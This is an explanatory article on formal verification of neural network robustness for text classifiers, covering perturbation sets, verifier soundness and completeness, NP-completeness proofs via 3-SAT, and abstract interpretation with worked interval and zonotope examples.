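# Formal verification of neural networks and its incompleteness for text models

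## What does it mean to verify that a text classifier is robust?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program has a stated property for every input in a stated set, whereas testing checks only some of those inputs. Engineers have long applied formal verification to hardware, software and network protocols. Over roughly the last decade, researchers have extended it to neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to example data rather than from rules a person wrote. A text classifier is a neural network that assigns a piece of text to one of a few classes. It may sort film reviews into positive and negative, sort news items by subject, or identify messages that ask a chatbot whether it is human.

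Nobody can write down a mathematical definition of a positive film review, so nobody can prove that a classifier recognises one. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) makes this point about neural networks generally. Researchers therefore work on narrower properties, and the one they have studied most is robustness, which means that a small change to the input should not change the output. In Albarghouthi's example, a network that labels "This movie is delightful" as positive should give the same label to "This movie is enjoyable".

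### From words to a margin

*Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (La Malfa, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested classifiers on short reviews of films, such as "this is art paying homage to art". Before a network can process a review, each word has to be converted into an embedding, a vector of real numbers that represents the word. For this review, each vector had 50 numbers and came from GloVe, a set of word vectors computed from how often words occur near one another. The seven words therefore become 350 numbers, plus filler if the network needs texts of equal length.

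The network uses these numbers to compute one score for each class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. Suppose "positive" scores 2.1 and "negative" scores 0.4. The margin is the score of the original class minus the highest score of any other class, here 1.7, and the label stays the same as long as the margin is above zero. With four news subjects, the margin compares the original class with the highest-scoring of the other three. Many classifiers end with a step called softmax, which converts the scores into probabilities but preserves their order, and therefore the sign of the margin.

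When La Malfa and colleagues replaced "art" with "graffiti", the network changed its classification from positive to negative because the new embedding reduced the margin of "positive" below zero.

### Which changes count

A robustness claim needs a perturbation set, which is the set of changed inputs for which the network's answer must stay the same. Perturbation sets come in two forms.

One such set is a finite list of texts. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives each replaceable position a list of admissible words, including the original, and takes every combination. The number of texts is the product of the lengths of the lists. If "paying", "homage" and both occurrences of "art" have five entries each and the other words stay fixed, the set has 5⁴ = 625 members, and a computer can run the classifier on all of them. A review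 with a hundred such positions would have 5¹⁰⁰ versions, about 8 × 10⁶⁹. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) uses sets of this kind, in which "best" may become "better" while "films" becomes "movies" in the same sentence. Yang and colleagues also consider a smaller set that limits the number of replaced words. Allowing at most one replacement reduces the 625 texts to 17.

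The other form is a continuous region of the embedding space. La Malfa and colleagues choose which words may change, hold the vectors of the rest fixed, and admit every point within a distance ε of the original. The region is a ball if distance is measured in a straight line, and a box if it is measured as the largest change in any single coordinate. Boxes can also have a different width in each coordinate. Both shapes contain infinitely many points, almost none of which are the embedding of a word. If the region contains the embedding of every text on a list, a proof for the region is also a proof for the list. A proof for the list does not establish robustness over the whole region, since the label may change at some point between the words' embeddings.

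The text benchmark in the field's annual competition uses boxes (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). It has 1,080 problems on two small classifiers, one for questions about whether a chatbot is a robot and one for medical queries. A single vector of 30 numbers represents a whole sentence, and each box encloses the vectors of reworded versions of one sentence.

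### The property

Write S for the perturbation set, y for the class that the network assigns to the original text, and m(x′) for the margin of y at a changed input x′. The classifier is robust on S if

**for all x′ in S: m(x′) > 0, where m(x′) = (score of y at x′) − (highest score of any other class at x′).**

The property holds exactly when the smallest margin in S is positive. A single x′ in S with a margin of zero or less is a counterexample and makes the property false. For the review above, the property is false for any S that includes the "graffiti" version.

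Accuracy is the share of texts in a test collection that the network labels the same way a person did, so a network can get a few wrong and still score well. The formula, by contrast, covers the surroundings of one text, and a single exception makes it false. A classifier could label 95% of reviews correctly and still not be robust around any of them.

Surviving an attack is evidence of robustness, but it is weaker than a proof. An attack searches for a counterexample, often by following the slope of the margin downhill from many random starting points. Finding one proves that the classifier is not robust, but when a search fails, a better one might still succeed. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to misclassify ten chosen points each, close to the edge of the permitted regions, and to behave well elsewhere. They then attacked the networks with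 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, and again with AutoAttack, which combines several strategies. The attacks found nothing in 206 of the 260 cases. In the two networks where the team measured the distance, the planted points were on average less than 0.001 from the decision boundary, where the label changes, inside regions with radii of 0.5 and 0.2. Because the networks were built to contain hidden counterexamples and their inputs were random vectors of at most 75 numbers, the result does not estimate how often ordinary classifiers have counterexamples that attacks miss. It does show that a network can withstand a very thorough attack even when the robustness formula is false.

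### Three verdicts

A verifier takes a network and a perturbation set and returns "verified", "counterexample" or "unknown". Many tools print "unsat" for "verified" and "sat" for "counterexample" because they treat the task as a search for a counterexample and report whether one exists.

| Verdict | What follows | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| verified | Every input in the perturbation set keeps the label | That the label is correct, or that inputs outside the set keep it |
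| counterexample | The property is false, and running the network on the supplied input confirms it | That many inputs change the label or, in a continuous set, that any real sentence does |
| unknown | Nothing about the property | That the network is unsafe |

The first row depends on the verifier being sound, meaning it answers "verified" only when the property is true. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always answers "verified" or produces a counterexample. An incomplete verifier is sound but may answer "unknown" even when the property is true.

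An incomplete verifier can fail to prove a property that is true, but the proofs it does produce are normally valid. In an example from Albarghouthi, a verifier has worked out that, over the whole perturbation set, the score of class 1 stays between 0.1 and 0.2 and the score of class 2 between 0.3 and 0.4. Class 2 then wins everywhere, by at least 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. If the range for class 2 is instead 0.15 to 0.4, the ranges overlap, the guaranteed margin drops to −0.05, and the verifier has to answer "unknown". Class 2 may still win everywhere, because the ranges are safe over-estimates and perhaps no input brings class 2 down to 0.15, or none does so while class 1 is at 0.2.

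An incomplete verifier gives up coverage, the share of true cases that it can prove. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Coverage is hard to measure because nobody knows how many of the undecided cases are true. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) use the verification success rate, the percentage of all regions that a verifier proves. Suppose a verifier proves robustness for 50 of 100 reviews and an attack breaks another 15. The success rate is 50%. The other 35 are undecided, so the number of true cases is between 50 and 85, and coverage is between 59% and 100%. A low success rate may come from a fragile network or a weak verifier, and the percentage alone does not show which.

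Some texts combine the last two verdicts. The online guide *Soundness and Completeness* uses a formal definition in which a verifier returns only "true" or "false", and "false" from an incomplete method means only "not verified".

The tools in use also fall short of both definitions, which describe methods in theory. Exact answers are computationally hard to find in general, so even a complete verifier leaves some cases undecided when it has a time limit. On six image classifiers that Ladner and colleagues describe, the leading tool, α,β-CROWN, left 2,994 of 60,000 problems undecided after 1,000 seconds each. Ordinary programming mistakes can also make a verifier unsound. Zhou and colleagues tested several verifiers on problems with planted counterexamples, where "verified" is always wrong, and three established tools gave that answer. They traced the errors of two of them to a shared software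 library that mishandled one type of layer, which its developers have since fixed. To discourage wrong answers, the competition awards 10 points for a correct result and none for "unknown", while an incorrect result loses 150. In the main track of 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 problems and had one result that was incorrect or lacked its counterexample, while Agate, an early prototype, had 955 such results.

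Probabilistic verifiers are, by design, not sound in the sense used here. They may wrongly return "verified" with a small probability, typically 0.01% according to Casadio and colleagues.

### Three distances

Another way to measure robustness is to find how far the perturbation set can grow before the label changes. The maximal safe radius is the largest distance from an input within which no point changes the label. It is the distance to the decision boundary, and nobody can compute it exactly for networks of realistic size. La Malfa and colleagues therefore bound it. The lower bound is the verified radius, the largest distance that a given verifier can prove safe, and the upper bound is the attack distance, the distance to the nearest label-changing input found by search.

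```
0 ------ verified radius ------ maximal safe radius ------ attack distance ----->
```

With a sound verifier, the verified radius never exceeds the maximal safe radius, which never exceeds the attack distance. In the film review, the maximal safe radius for "art" can be no larger than the distance between the vectors for "art" and "graffiti", whichever verifier one uses. La Malfa and colleagues illustrate the two bounds with the word "strange". Its neighbour "odd" lies inside the verified radius, so the substitution is certain to keep the label. "Timeless" lies between the verified radius and the attack distance, so its position alone does not determine the label.

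The gap between the lower and upper bounds on the maximal safe radius can be very wide. For short film reviews with 50-dimensional GloVe vectors, the average verified radius was 0.007 of the diameter of the embedding space, and the average attack distance was 0.646, about ninety times as much. The gap is this wide partly because the team recorded the full diameter wherever the search found no word that changed the label. The search also tried only real words, whereas the maximal safe radius depends on every point in the space.

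Distance can also be the number of replaced words, the measure Yang and colleagues use. In the review "it's not horrible just horribly mediocre", La Malfa and colleagues replaced "horrible" with "gratifying" and "horribly" with "decently", and the label changed from negative to positive. If both replacements are admissible, the attack distance in words is at most 2, so the maximal safe radius is at most 1.

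### An unchanged label and a correct one

In the formula above, y is the class that the network assigns to the original text. In *When to Trust AI*, Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) also define the maximal safe radius this way, but they define local robustness with the true label, as Yang and colleagues do. The two versions agree whenever the network classifies the original text correctly. When it does not, the true-label version is false because the unchanged text is a counterexample. The version that uses the network's own class may still be provable out to a large radius, and the proof then shows that the network gives the same wrong class throughout the region. By that version, a classifier that labels every text "positive" is robust on every perturbation set.

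Even if the original label is correct, it may be wrong for the reworded text, because new wording can change the meaning. La Malfa and colleagues proved that for some longer film reviews, the label stays the same when any single word is replaced with any other, including its opposite. One such swap seldom reverses the opinion in a hundred-word review, but it easily can in a seven-word review, and then the label should change. When they replaced "many" with "worst" in a positive review, the classifier switched to negative, which may have been the right response.

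Casadio and colleagues asked a language model to rephrase the chatbot message "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" One of the results was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" Only the first asks whether the chatbot is human. If the embeddings of both fall inside one verified region, the classifier provably gives them the same label, which is wrong for one of them.

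## Why is an exact answer so hard to compute?

A complete verifier has to decide whether the smallest margin in the perturbation set is positive. This would be easy if the network only multiplied its inputs by fixed weights and added up the results. The difference between two scores would then be a linear function, and its minimum over a box would be at a corner determined by the signs of its weights. But such a network can represent very little, since stacking linear layers gives the same kind of function as a single layer, as Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues explain in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2025). Practical networks therefore apply a non-linear activation function after each weighted sum. The most common is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which returns its input when positive and zero otherwise.

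### One linear problem for each pattern of neurons

A ReLU is on when its input is positive and off when its input is negative. When on, it passes the input through unchanged, and when off, it outputs zero, so it is linear in either state. Once every neuron has a fixed state, the whole network is linear too. A verifier can then write down linear inequalities for the box, for the state of each neuron and for one rival class scoring at least as high as the original class, and look for an input that satisfies them all. This is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently even with thousands of variables. (A ball measured in straight-line distance has a curved surface, so linear inequalities cannot describe it exactly.)

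*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the effect of ReLUs with a network that has one input and two neurons and computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Each neuron can be on or off, which gives four patterns. When x is positive, the first neuron is on, the second is off, and the output is x. When x is negative, the states are reversed, but the output is still x. The other two patterns fit only x = 0, so they would contribute nothing to a verifier that checked all four.

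Some neurons need no case distinction because their input keeps the same sign over the whole perturbation set. The others are unstable, meaning their input can be positive or negative within the set. With k unstable neurons, there are up to 2ᵏ patterns. For k = 50, that is about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ patterns, which would take about 36 years to check at a million linear programs per second. Katz and colleagues found that splitting every neuron into cases is practical only for very small networks.

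The number of patterns alone does not prove that the problem is hard, because many of the patterns may be impossible and a cleverer algorithm might avoid checking most of the rest. The evidence that no algorithm can compute an exact answer quickly for every network comes from logic.

### A logic puzzle inside a network

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of variables can each be made true or false so that every clause in a given list is true. Each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or". An assignment is easy to check, but no known algorithm always finds one, or rules one out, in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

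NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. For 3-SAT, the certificate is a satisfying assignment. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. 3-SAT is NP-complete. Computer scientists generally assume that no NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, which they write as P ≠ NP.

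Katz and colleagues translated 3-SAT into a question about ReLU networks. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and three small pieces of network do the logic:

- The clause "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃). If all three inputs are 0, the result is 0. If one or more are 1, the ReLU outputs zero and the result is exactly 1.
- "Not x" becomes 1 − x.
- "And" becomes a sum. With n clauses, the sum is n when every clause is true and smaller otherwise.

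In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) work through a formula with four variables, here called a, b, c and d: (a or b or c) and (not a or b or not c) and (not b or c or d). The table shows what the network computes for two assignments.

| | a = 1, b = 0, c = 1, d = 0 | a = 0, b = 1, c = 0, d = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a or b or c | 1 − ReLU(1 − 2) = 1 | 1 − ReLU(1 − 1) = 1 |
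| not a or b or not c | 1 − ReLU(1 − 0) = 0 | 1 − ReLU(1 − 3) = 1 |
| not b or c or d | 1 − ReLU(1 − 2) = 1 | 1 − ReLU(1 − 1) = 1 |
| Sum | 2 | 3 |

The second assignment satisfies the formula. Of the 16 possible assignments, ten do.

So far the translation works only if every input is exactly 0 or 1, but a box also contains every value in between. When all four inputs are 0.5, each clause receives 1.5 and outputs 1, so the sum is 3. The same would happen with any formula, even one that no assignment satisfies. Katz and colleagues therefore gave each input an extra piece that computes ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for a very small ε, and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. This was meant to admit only inputs within ε of 0 or 1.

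### The repair

The added piece does not work. At x = ½ both of its ReLUs are off and it outputs 0, which is within the permitted range. Sälzer and Lange noticed the problem at x = 2ε and pointed out that every x between 0 and 1 passes. They published a repair in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) and expanded it in the 2022 article. Katz's team also corrected this part in a later version of their paper. The new piece uses ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½), which is the distance of x from ½. For x between 0 and 1, this distance reaches its maximum of ½ only at 0 and 1.

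Sälzer and Lange then fit the whole puzzle into a single hidden layer. For v variables, the network computes

**N(x) = Σ [ReLU(½ − xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − ½)] − Σ ReLU(1 − sⱼ),**

where the first sum runs over the variables, the second runs over the clauses, and sⱼ is the sum of the three terms in clause j. The first sum is at most v/2, and it is that large only if every input is 0 or 1. The second sum subtracts something for each clause that is false. N(x) therefore equals v/2 exactly at the satisfying assignments and is smaller everywhere else in the box.

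This becomes a robustness problem if the original class has the constant score v/2, the only other class has the score N(x), and the original input is the centre of the box, where every coordinate is 0.5. In the example, the margin is 2 − N(x), which is 2 at the centre, 1 at the first assignment in the table and 0 at the second, so the second is a counterexample. The classifier is robust on the box if and only if the formula has no satisfying assignment, so a verifier that always answered quickly would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

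The original proof had a second gap. To show that the problem belongs to NP, Katz and colleagues used the counterexample as the certificate, since it can be checked by running the network on it. But a counterexample consists of real numbers, and they did not rule out that writing it down could take an enormous number of digits. Sälzer and Lange use the on/off pattern of the neurons instead. Given the pattern, a linear program finds a matching input, and a standard theorem about linear programs guarantees that there is one with a manageable number of digits. Neither flaw changes the conclusion that the problem is NP-complete.

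The problem remains NP-complete for several kinds of simpler network. The one-layer construction already shows that the hardness does not depend on having many layers, and Sälzer and Lange show that the weights and biases can be limited to one negative value, zero and one positive value. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows that the problem is also NP-complete for deep networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and at most four neurons per layer. Limiting the total number of ReLUs does help. If that number stays below a fixed bound while the rest of the network grows, the number of patterns is also bounded, and checking them all takes polynomial time.

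### Finding, proving, measuring and counting

Robustness raises several computational problems, some harder than others. Yang and colleagues distinguish four for word substitutions. The complexity classes in the table hold when the network is unrestricted.

| Task | Class | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Find a counterexample | NP | A "yes" has a certificate that is quick to check |
| Prove that there is none | coNP | A "no" has a certificate that is quick to check |
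| Find the nearest counterexample | NP-hard | At least as hard as every problem in NP |
| Count the counterexamples | #P-hard | At least as hard as counting the certificates of any problem in NP |

The first two tasks answer the same question, and a complete verifier can do both, but they differ in the evidence it can give. A counterexample is quick to check, but a proof of robustness may have to cover a huge number of neuron patterns, and nobody knows how to keep such proofs short for every network. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) and *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* both show that proving robustness is coNP-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in coNP, even for networks four neurons wide. So if every robust network had a short proof of robustness, NP and coNP would be the same class, which most computer scientists doubt.

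Finding the nearest counterexample also answers the first question, because one can compare its distance with the radius of the perturbation set. Counting the counterexamples answers it too, since the count is zero exactly when the network is robust. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) proved in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* that counting is #P-complete by matching each satisfying assignment of a formula with one counterexample. In the four-variable example above, the box contains exactly ten counterexamples, one for each satisfying assignment. Because a continuous region can also contain infinitely many, Marzari and colleagues count points on a fine grid.

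These classes depend on some technical choices. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, proves that robustness is in coNP if distance is either the largest change in any coordinate or the sum of the changes. His proof does not cover straight-line distance, but he shows that the problem is at least as hard there. The results above also assume exact fractions, while computers round. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) cites a proof that verification with fixed-width numbers is PSPACE-complete when the property refers to their individual bits. PSPACE contains every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, including all of NP and coNP. For smooth activation functions such as GELU, which is common in transformers, the problem is at least as hard as for ReLUs, but its exact class is unknown, according to *Scaling Neural Network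 Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026).

### Approximating the radius

Some NP-hard problems become easy if an approximate answer is good enough. For the maximal safe radius, an approximate answer would be a verified radius with a guarantee that the true maximum is at most, say, twice as large.

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a certified radius within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n of the distance to the nearest counterexample for every ReLU network with n neurons. The o(1) term shrinks towards zero as n grows, and the abstract gives the factor as 0.99 ln n. For n = 10,000 that would be about 9, but the theorem concerns growth with n and doesn't set a limit for any particular network size.

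The theorem covers only ℓ₁ distance, the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates, and not the boxes or the balls defined by straight-line distance in the previous section. It also does not rule out a fast algorithm that guarantees a much weaker ratio, such as one proportional to n.

The proof starts from set cover, the problem of finding the fewest sets in a collection that together contain every element. Weng and colleagues give the network one input per set and start with all inputs at 0. Raising an input almost to 1 selects its set and adds almost 1 to the distance. The label changes only when the selected sets cover every element, so the distance to the nearest counterexample is almost exactly the size of the smallest cover. Earlier work had shown that set cover is hard to approximate within (1 − o(1)) ln n, where n is the number of elements. In the network, n is supposed to be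 the number of neurons, but the construction also needs neurons for the sets and more ReLUs for its maximum and minimum operations. Counting all of these could make the constant in front of the logarithm smaller than 0.99, but the growth would still be logarithmic.

Estimating the smallest margin roughly is, in general, no easier than computing it exactly. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* shows that it is NP-hard to tell networks whose smallest output is 0 from networks whose smallest output is at least about one-eighth of the number of clauses in the underlying formula. That gap grows with the number of clauses, so even a coarse estimate would distinguish the two cases.

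### Word lists

Lists of substitute words also create too many cases to check one by one. A message with 20 replaceable words and five substitutes for each has 6²⁰ versions, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵, and a computer that classified a million texts per second would need about 116 years to check them all.

The number of cases only partly explains the difficulty. Suppose a classifier with two classes gives each word a fixed number of points and adds them up. The worst text then consists of the worst word at each position. Finding it means looking up 6 words at each of 20 positions, or 120 look-ups, even though the set has 6²⁰ members. This shortcut fails when words interact, as they do in a network with hidden neurons, because the effect of one replacement then depends on the others.

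The problem is hard even if each word has only one substitute. Each variable in the four-variable formula can stand for a position in a text, with 0 as the embedding of the original word and 1 as the embedding of its substitute. There are then 2⁴ = 16 possible texts. If one class always scores 2.5 and the other scores the sum of the clauses, the label changes on the ten texts that satisfy the formula. Every input is now 0 or 1 by construction, so the translation by Katz and colleagues works without its faulty piece. Yang and colleagues show that limiting how many words may change at once makes exhaustive checking feasible, but the result then covers only texts within that limit.

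A verifier can avoid the list by working with a continuous region that contains all the embeddings, but it then has to deal with the unstable neurons.

### Easy cases and partial answers

These results are all about the worst case. They show that no fast method works for every network, assuming P ≠ NP, but the proofs use networks built to encode puzzles. A network trained to sort film reviews may be much easier to verify.

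Reluplex, a program by Katz and colleagues, splits a neuron into its two states only when it has to. They ran it on 45 networks for a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs and therefore up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, patterns, but many of the ReLUs turned out to be irrelevant to the search. Reluplex proved several properties, for example that the system always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away. However, according to Weng and colleagues, a single robustness query on a network of this size could take a few hours. These networks also have only five inputs, compared with 350 for the seven-word film review. Later complete verifiers use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and discards those it can settle early.

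*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that the difficulty does not, in general, depend on perfectly tuned weights, because it can survive a little random noise. Soltanalian builds networks from formulas in which either every clause can be true at once or at least a tenth are false under any assignment. The largest output of the network differs between these two cases by a gap that grows in proportion to the number of clauses, m. Random noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, on every weight and bias also adds up as the network grows, but more slowly than the gap, and the probability that it changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8). A complete verifier that was fast on average over the noise, for every starting network, would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for 3-SAT. The result rules out one general reason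 to expect typical trained networks to be easy to verify, though Soltanalian does not claim that they are hard.

A verifier that may answer "unknown" does not have to solve these puzzles. In the same paper as their hardness theorem, Weng and colleagues present two algorithms that certify a radius without splitting any neurons. On image classifiers small enough for Reluplex to compute the exact radius, the certified radius was within a factor of two to three of it, and the algorithms ran more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex. They also handled networks with over 10,000 neurons in tens of seconds on a single processor core. However, neither algorithm guarantees how close its radius will be to the exact one on a new network.

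## How does abstract interpretation prove robustness without testing every input?

Weng and colleagues' algorithms calculate limits that the network's scores cannot cross for any input in the perturbation set. Many fast verifiers work this way, and the general theory behind them is abstract interpretation. It replaces a complicated set of values with a simpler set that contains it, such as a range from a lowest to a highest value. Albarghouthi describes this as running the network on an infinite set of inputs at once.

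### From loops to layers

Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed abstract interpretation in Grenoble in the 1970s to analyse ordinary programs. According to *History of Abstract Interpretation* (Giacobazzi and Ranzato, 2021), Radhia sketched an analysis in 1974 that tracked a lower and an upper bound for each numerical variable. Such bounds can show, before the program runs, that a number may become too large for the computer to store.

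The Cousots described the method in a 1975 research report. One of their examples was a program that sets j to 1 and keeps adding 1 as long as j is at most 10. The analysis proved only that j is at least 11 when the loop ends, although j is then exactly 11. Tracking a growing range through a loop might take forever, so the analysis replaced the upper bound with infinity as soon as the bound increased. *Abstract interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1977) then presented a general theory that unified many seemingly unrelated kinds of program analysis.

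Values in a feed-forward network only pass from one layer to the next, so there are no loops. A verifier can go through the layers once, in order, and never has to widen a bound to infinity. Networks are hard to verify because they are large.

### Why the proof holds

A verifier based on abstract interpretation works with shapes, which are sets that a computer can describe with a limited amount of data. For each layer f, it has a matching step f# that turns one shape into another. The step is sound if, for every shape A,

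**f(A) ⊆ f#(A),**

meaning that the new shape contains every value the layer can produce from a point in A. It may also contain values that the layer cannot produce.

Abstract interpretation proves robustness one layer at a time. The first shape contains the whole perturbation set. If a shape contains every value that can enter a layer, the next shape contains every value that can leave it. The last shape therefore contains every margin that the network can produce on the perturbation set, and if all the margins in that shape are positive, the network is robust. The shapes may also contain points that the network cannot produce, which can prevent a proof of a true property but cannot lead to a proof of a false one.

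*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a layer that turns (x₁, x₂) into (2x₁ − x₂, x₂). The inputs are the four points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), and the property to prove is that the first output is never below −2. The property holds because the first outputs are −1, 1, −1 and 2. The smallest box around the inputs lets x₁ range from 0 to 2 and x₂ from 1 to 3, so the first output could be as low as 2 × 0 − 3 = −3, and the verifier returns "unknown". The −3 comes from the point (0, 3), which is in the box but is not an input. A slanted shape that fits the four points more closely gives a lower bound of −2, which proves the property.

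Each new type of layer, and each new way of bounding one, needs its own proof of soundness. People usually write these proofs by hand, but *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) presents a way to automate them.

### The first large networks

Gehr and colleagues built the verifier AI2 on this theory. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) credits it as the first use of abstract interpretation to verify neural networks. Gehr and colleagues mention an earlier method that also used abstraction, but its developers had shown it to work only on a six-neuron network. AI2 handled image classifiers with up to 53,000 neurons.

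In one test, the network had to recognise a handwritten 8 even if any of its 84 brightest pixels became brighter, each by its own amount. At standard computer precision, this allows more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ different images. AI2 proved in a single run that the network classifies all of them as an 8.

To pass a shape through a ReLU, AI2 splits it where the neuron's input is zero. It leaves the positive part unchanged, sets the neuron's value to zero in the negative part, and encloses both parts in a new shape. This works with several kinds of shape, which the team compared on a network with nine layers of 200 neurons, using 60 properties made from ten images of digits and six levels of brightening. AI2 proved 11 of the properties with boxes and 43 with zonotopes, which can have slanted sides. At least 32 of the properties it couldn't prove with boxes were therefore true. Using up to 64 zonotopes at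 a time raised the total to 45.

Reluplex, the complete verifier from the previous section, proved none of the 60 within an hour each, although it found counterexamples to some. General polyhedra, which can have any number of flat sides at any angle, are more precise than zonotopes but took several days even on the smallest networks.

### A network to work through by hand

A very small network is enough to show how the different shapes work. It has one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output, the margin:

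**z₁ = x, h₁ = ReLU(z₁)**

**z₂ = x − 0.5, h₂ = ReLU(z₂)**

**m = 0.6 − h₁ + 2h₂**

The exact margin m depends on which neurons are on. When x is negative, both are off and m = 0.6. Between 0 and 0.5, only the first is on, so m = 0.6 − x, which falls to 0.1. Above 0.5, both are on and m = 0.6 − x + 2(x − 0.5) = x − 0.4, which rises to 0.6 at x = 1. The smallest margin is 0.1, at x = 0.5, so the network is robust.

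A verifier has only the weights and the range of x, not this formula for the margin. Both neurons are unstable, since z₁ ranges from −1 to 1 and z₂ from −1.5 to 0.5.

### Boxes

The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which stores a lower bound l and an upper bound u for each neuron. For an affine layer, which multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W and adds a vector b, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each range by its centre μ = (l + u)/2 and its radius r = (u − l)/2. The layer changes them to

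**μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,**

where |W| is the matrix W without its minus signs. The new bounds are μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so its output lies between ReLU(l) and ReLU(u).

| | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ | −1 | 1 |
| h₁ | 0 | 1 |
| z₂ | −1 − 0.5 = −1.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| h₂ | 0 | 0.5 |
| m | 0.6 − 1 + 2 × 0 = −0.4 | 0.6 − 0 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.6 |

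The formula with centres and radii gives the same result. The centre of m is 0.6 − 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 = 0.6 and its radius is 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 = 1, so m lies between −0.4 and 1.6.

The lower bound is negative, so the verifier returns "unknown". The ranges for h₁ and h₂ are exact, and the error arises only when the last step combines them. A margin of −0.4 would require h₁ = 1, which happens only at x = 1, and h₂ = 0, which happens only when x is at most 0.5. No x meets both conditions, but the verifier can't rule out the combination because separate ranges don't show that both neurons depend on the same x.

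Boxes are usually this imprecise on networks trained in the ordinary way, but Gowal and colleagues found that training can adapt networks to them. They trained image classifiers to label images correctly and to score well in the worst case allowed by the boxes. They then tested handwritten digits whose pixels could each change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. A complete verifier left 8.05% of the test images without a proven correct label, compared with 19.32% for the best earlier method.

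Albarghouthi describes a theorem that for any robust network, there is another network that computes almost the same function and can be proved robust using boxes. But the theorem does not help to verify the original network.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps track of the shared dependence on x. It describes each neuron with a formula

**a₀ + a₁ε₁ + a₂ε₂ + …,**

where each noise symbol ε can take any value between −1 and 1. Two neurons whose formulas contain the same symbol vary together. To find the lowest value of a formula, one sets each symbol with a positive coefficient to −1 and each symbol with a negative coefficient to 1, as *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) explains.

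An affine layer multiplies and adds the formulas, which is exact. A ReLU is exact too if its input keeps the same sign. For an unstable neuron, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, replaced AI2's cutting and enclosing with a direct formula that is faster and more precise. Their verifier, DeepZ, uses

**h = λz + μ + με_new, where λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).**

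The new symbol stands for the unknown difference between the ReLU and a straight line of slope λ. On a graph of h against z, the formula covers a parallelogram around the bent line of the ReLU. Singh and colleagues proved that this choice of λ minimizes the parallelogram's area.

In the example, x = ε₁, and the calculation goes as follows:

- The first neuron has l = −1 and u = 1, so λ = 1/2 and μ = 1/4. This gives h₁ = 0.25 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.25ε₂.
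- The second neuron has l = −1.5 and u = 0.5, so λ = 0.5/2 = 0.25 and μ = 0.75/4 = 0.1875. This gives h₂ = 0.25(ε₁ − 0.5) + 0.1875 + 0.1875ε₃ = 0.0625 + 0.25ε₁ + 0.1875ε₃.
- The margin is m = 0.6 − h₁ + 2h₂ = 0.475 + (−0.5 + 0.5)ε₁ − 0.25ε₂ + 0.375ε₃.

The ε₁ terms cancel, which is impossible with boxes. The remaining expression is at least 0.475 − 0.25 − 0.375 = −0.15. This bound is tighter than −0.4 but still negative, so the answer is again "unknown".

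If the constant in the margin were 0.8 instead of 0.6, every bound would rise by 0.2. The zonotope's lower bound would then be 0.05, which would prove the network robust. The lower bound from boxes would still be negative, at −0.2, so boxes could not prove it.

A zonotope can be less precise than a box about the range of a single neuron. In the example, the zonotope's formula for h₁ allows values down to −0.5, while the box has the correct minimum of 0, since a ReLU's output is never negative. The zonotope still does better overall in this example because the relation between the two neurons matters more than the range of either.

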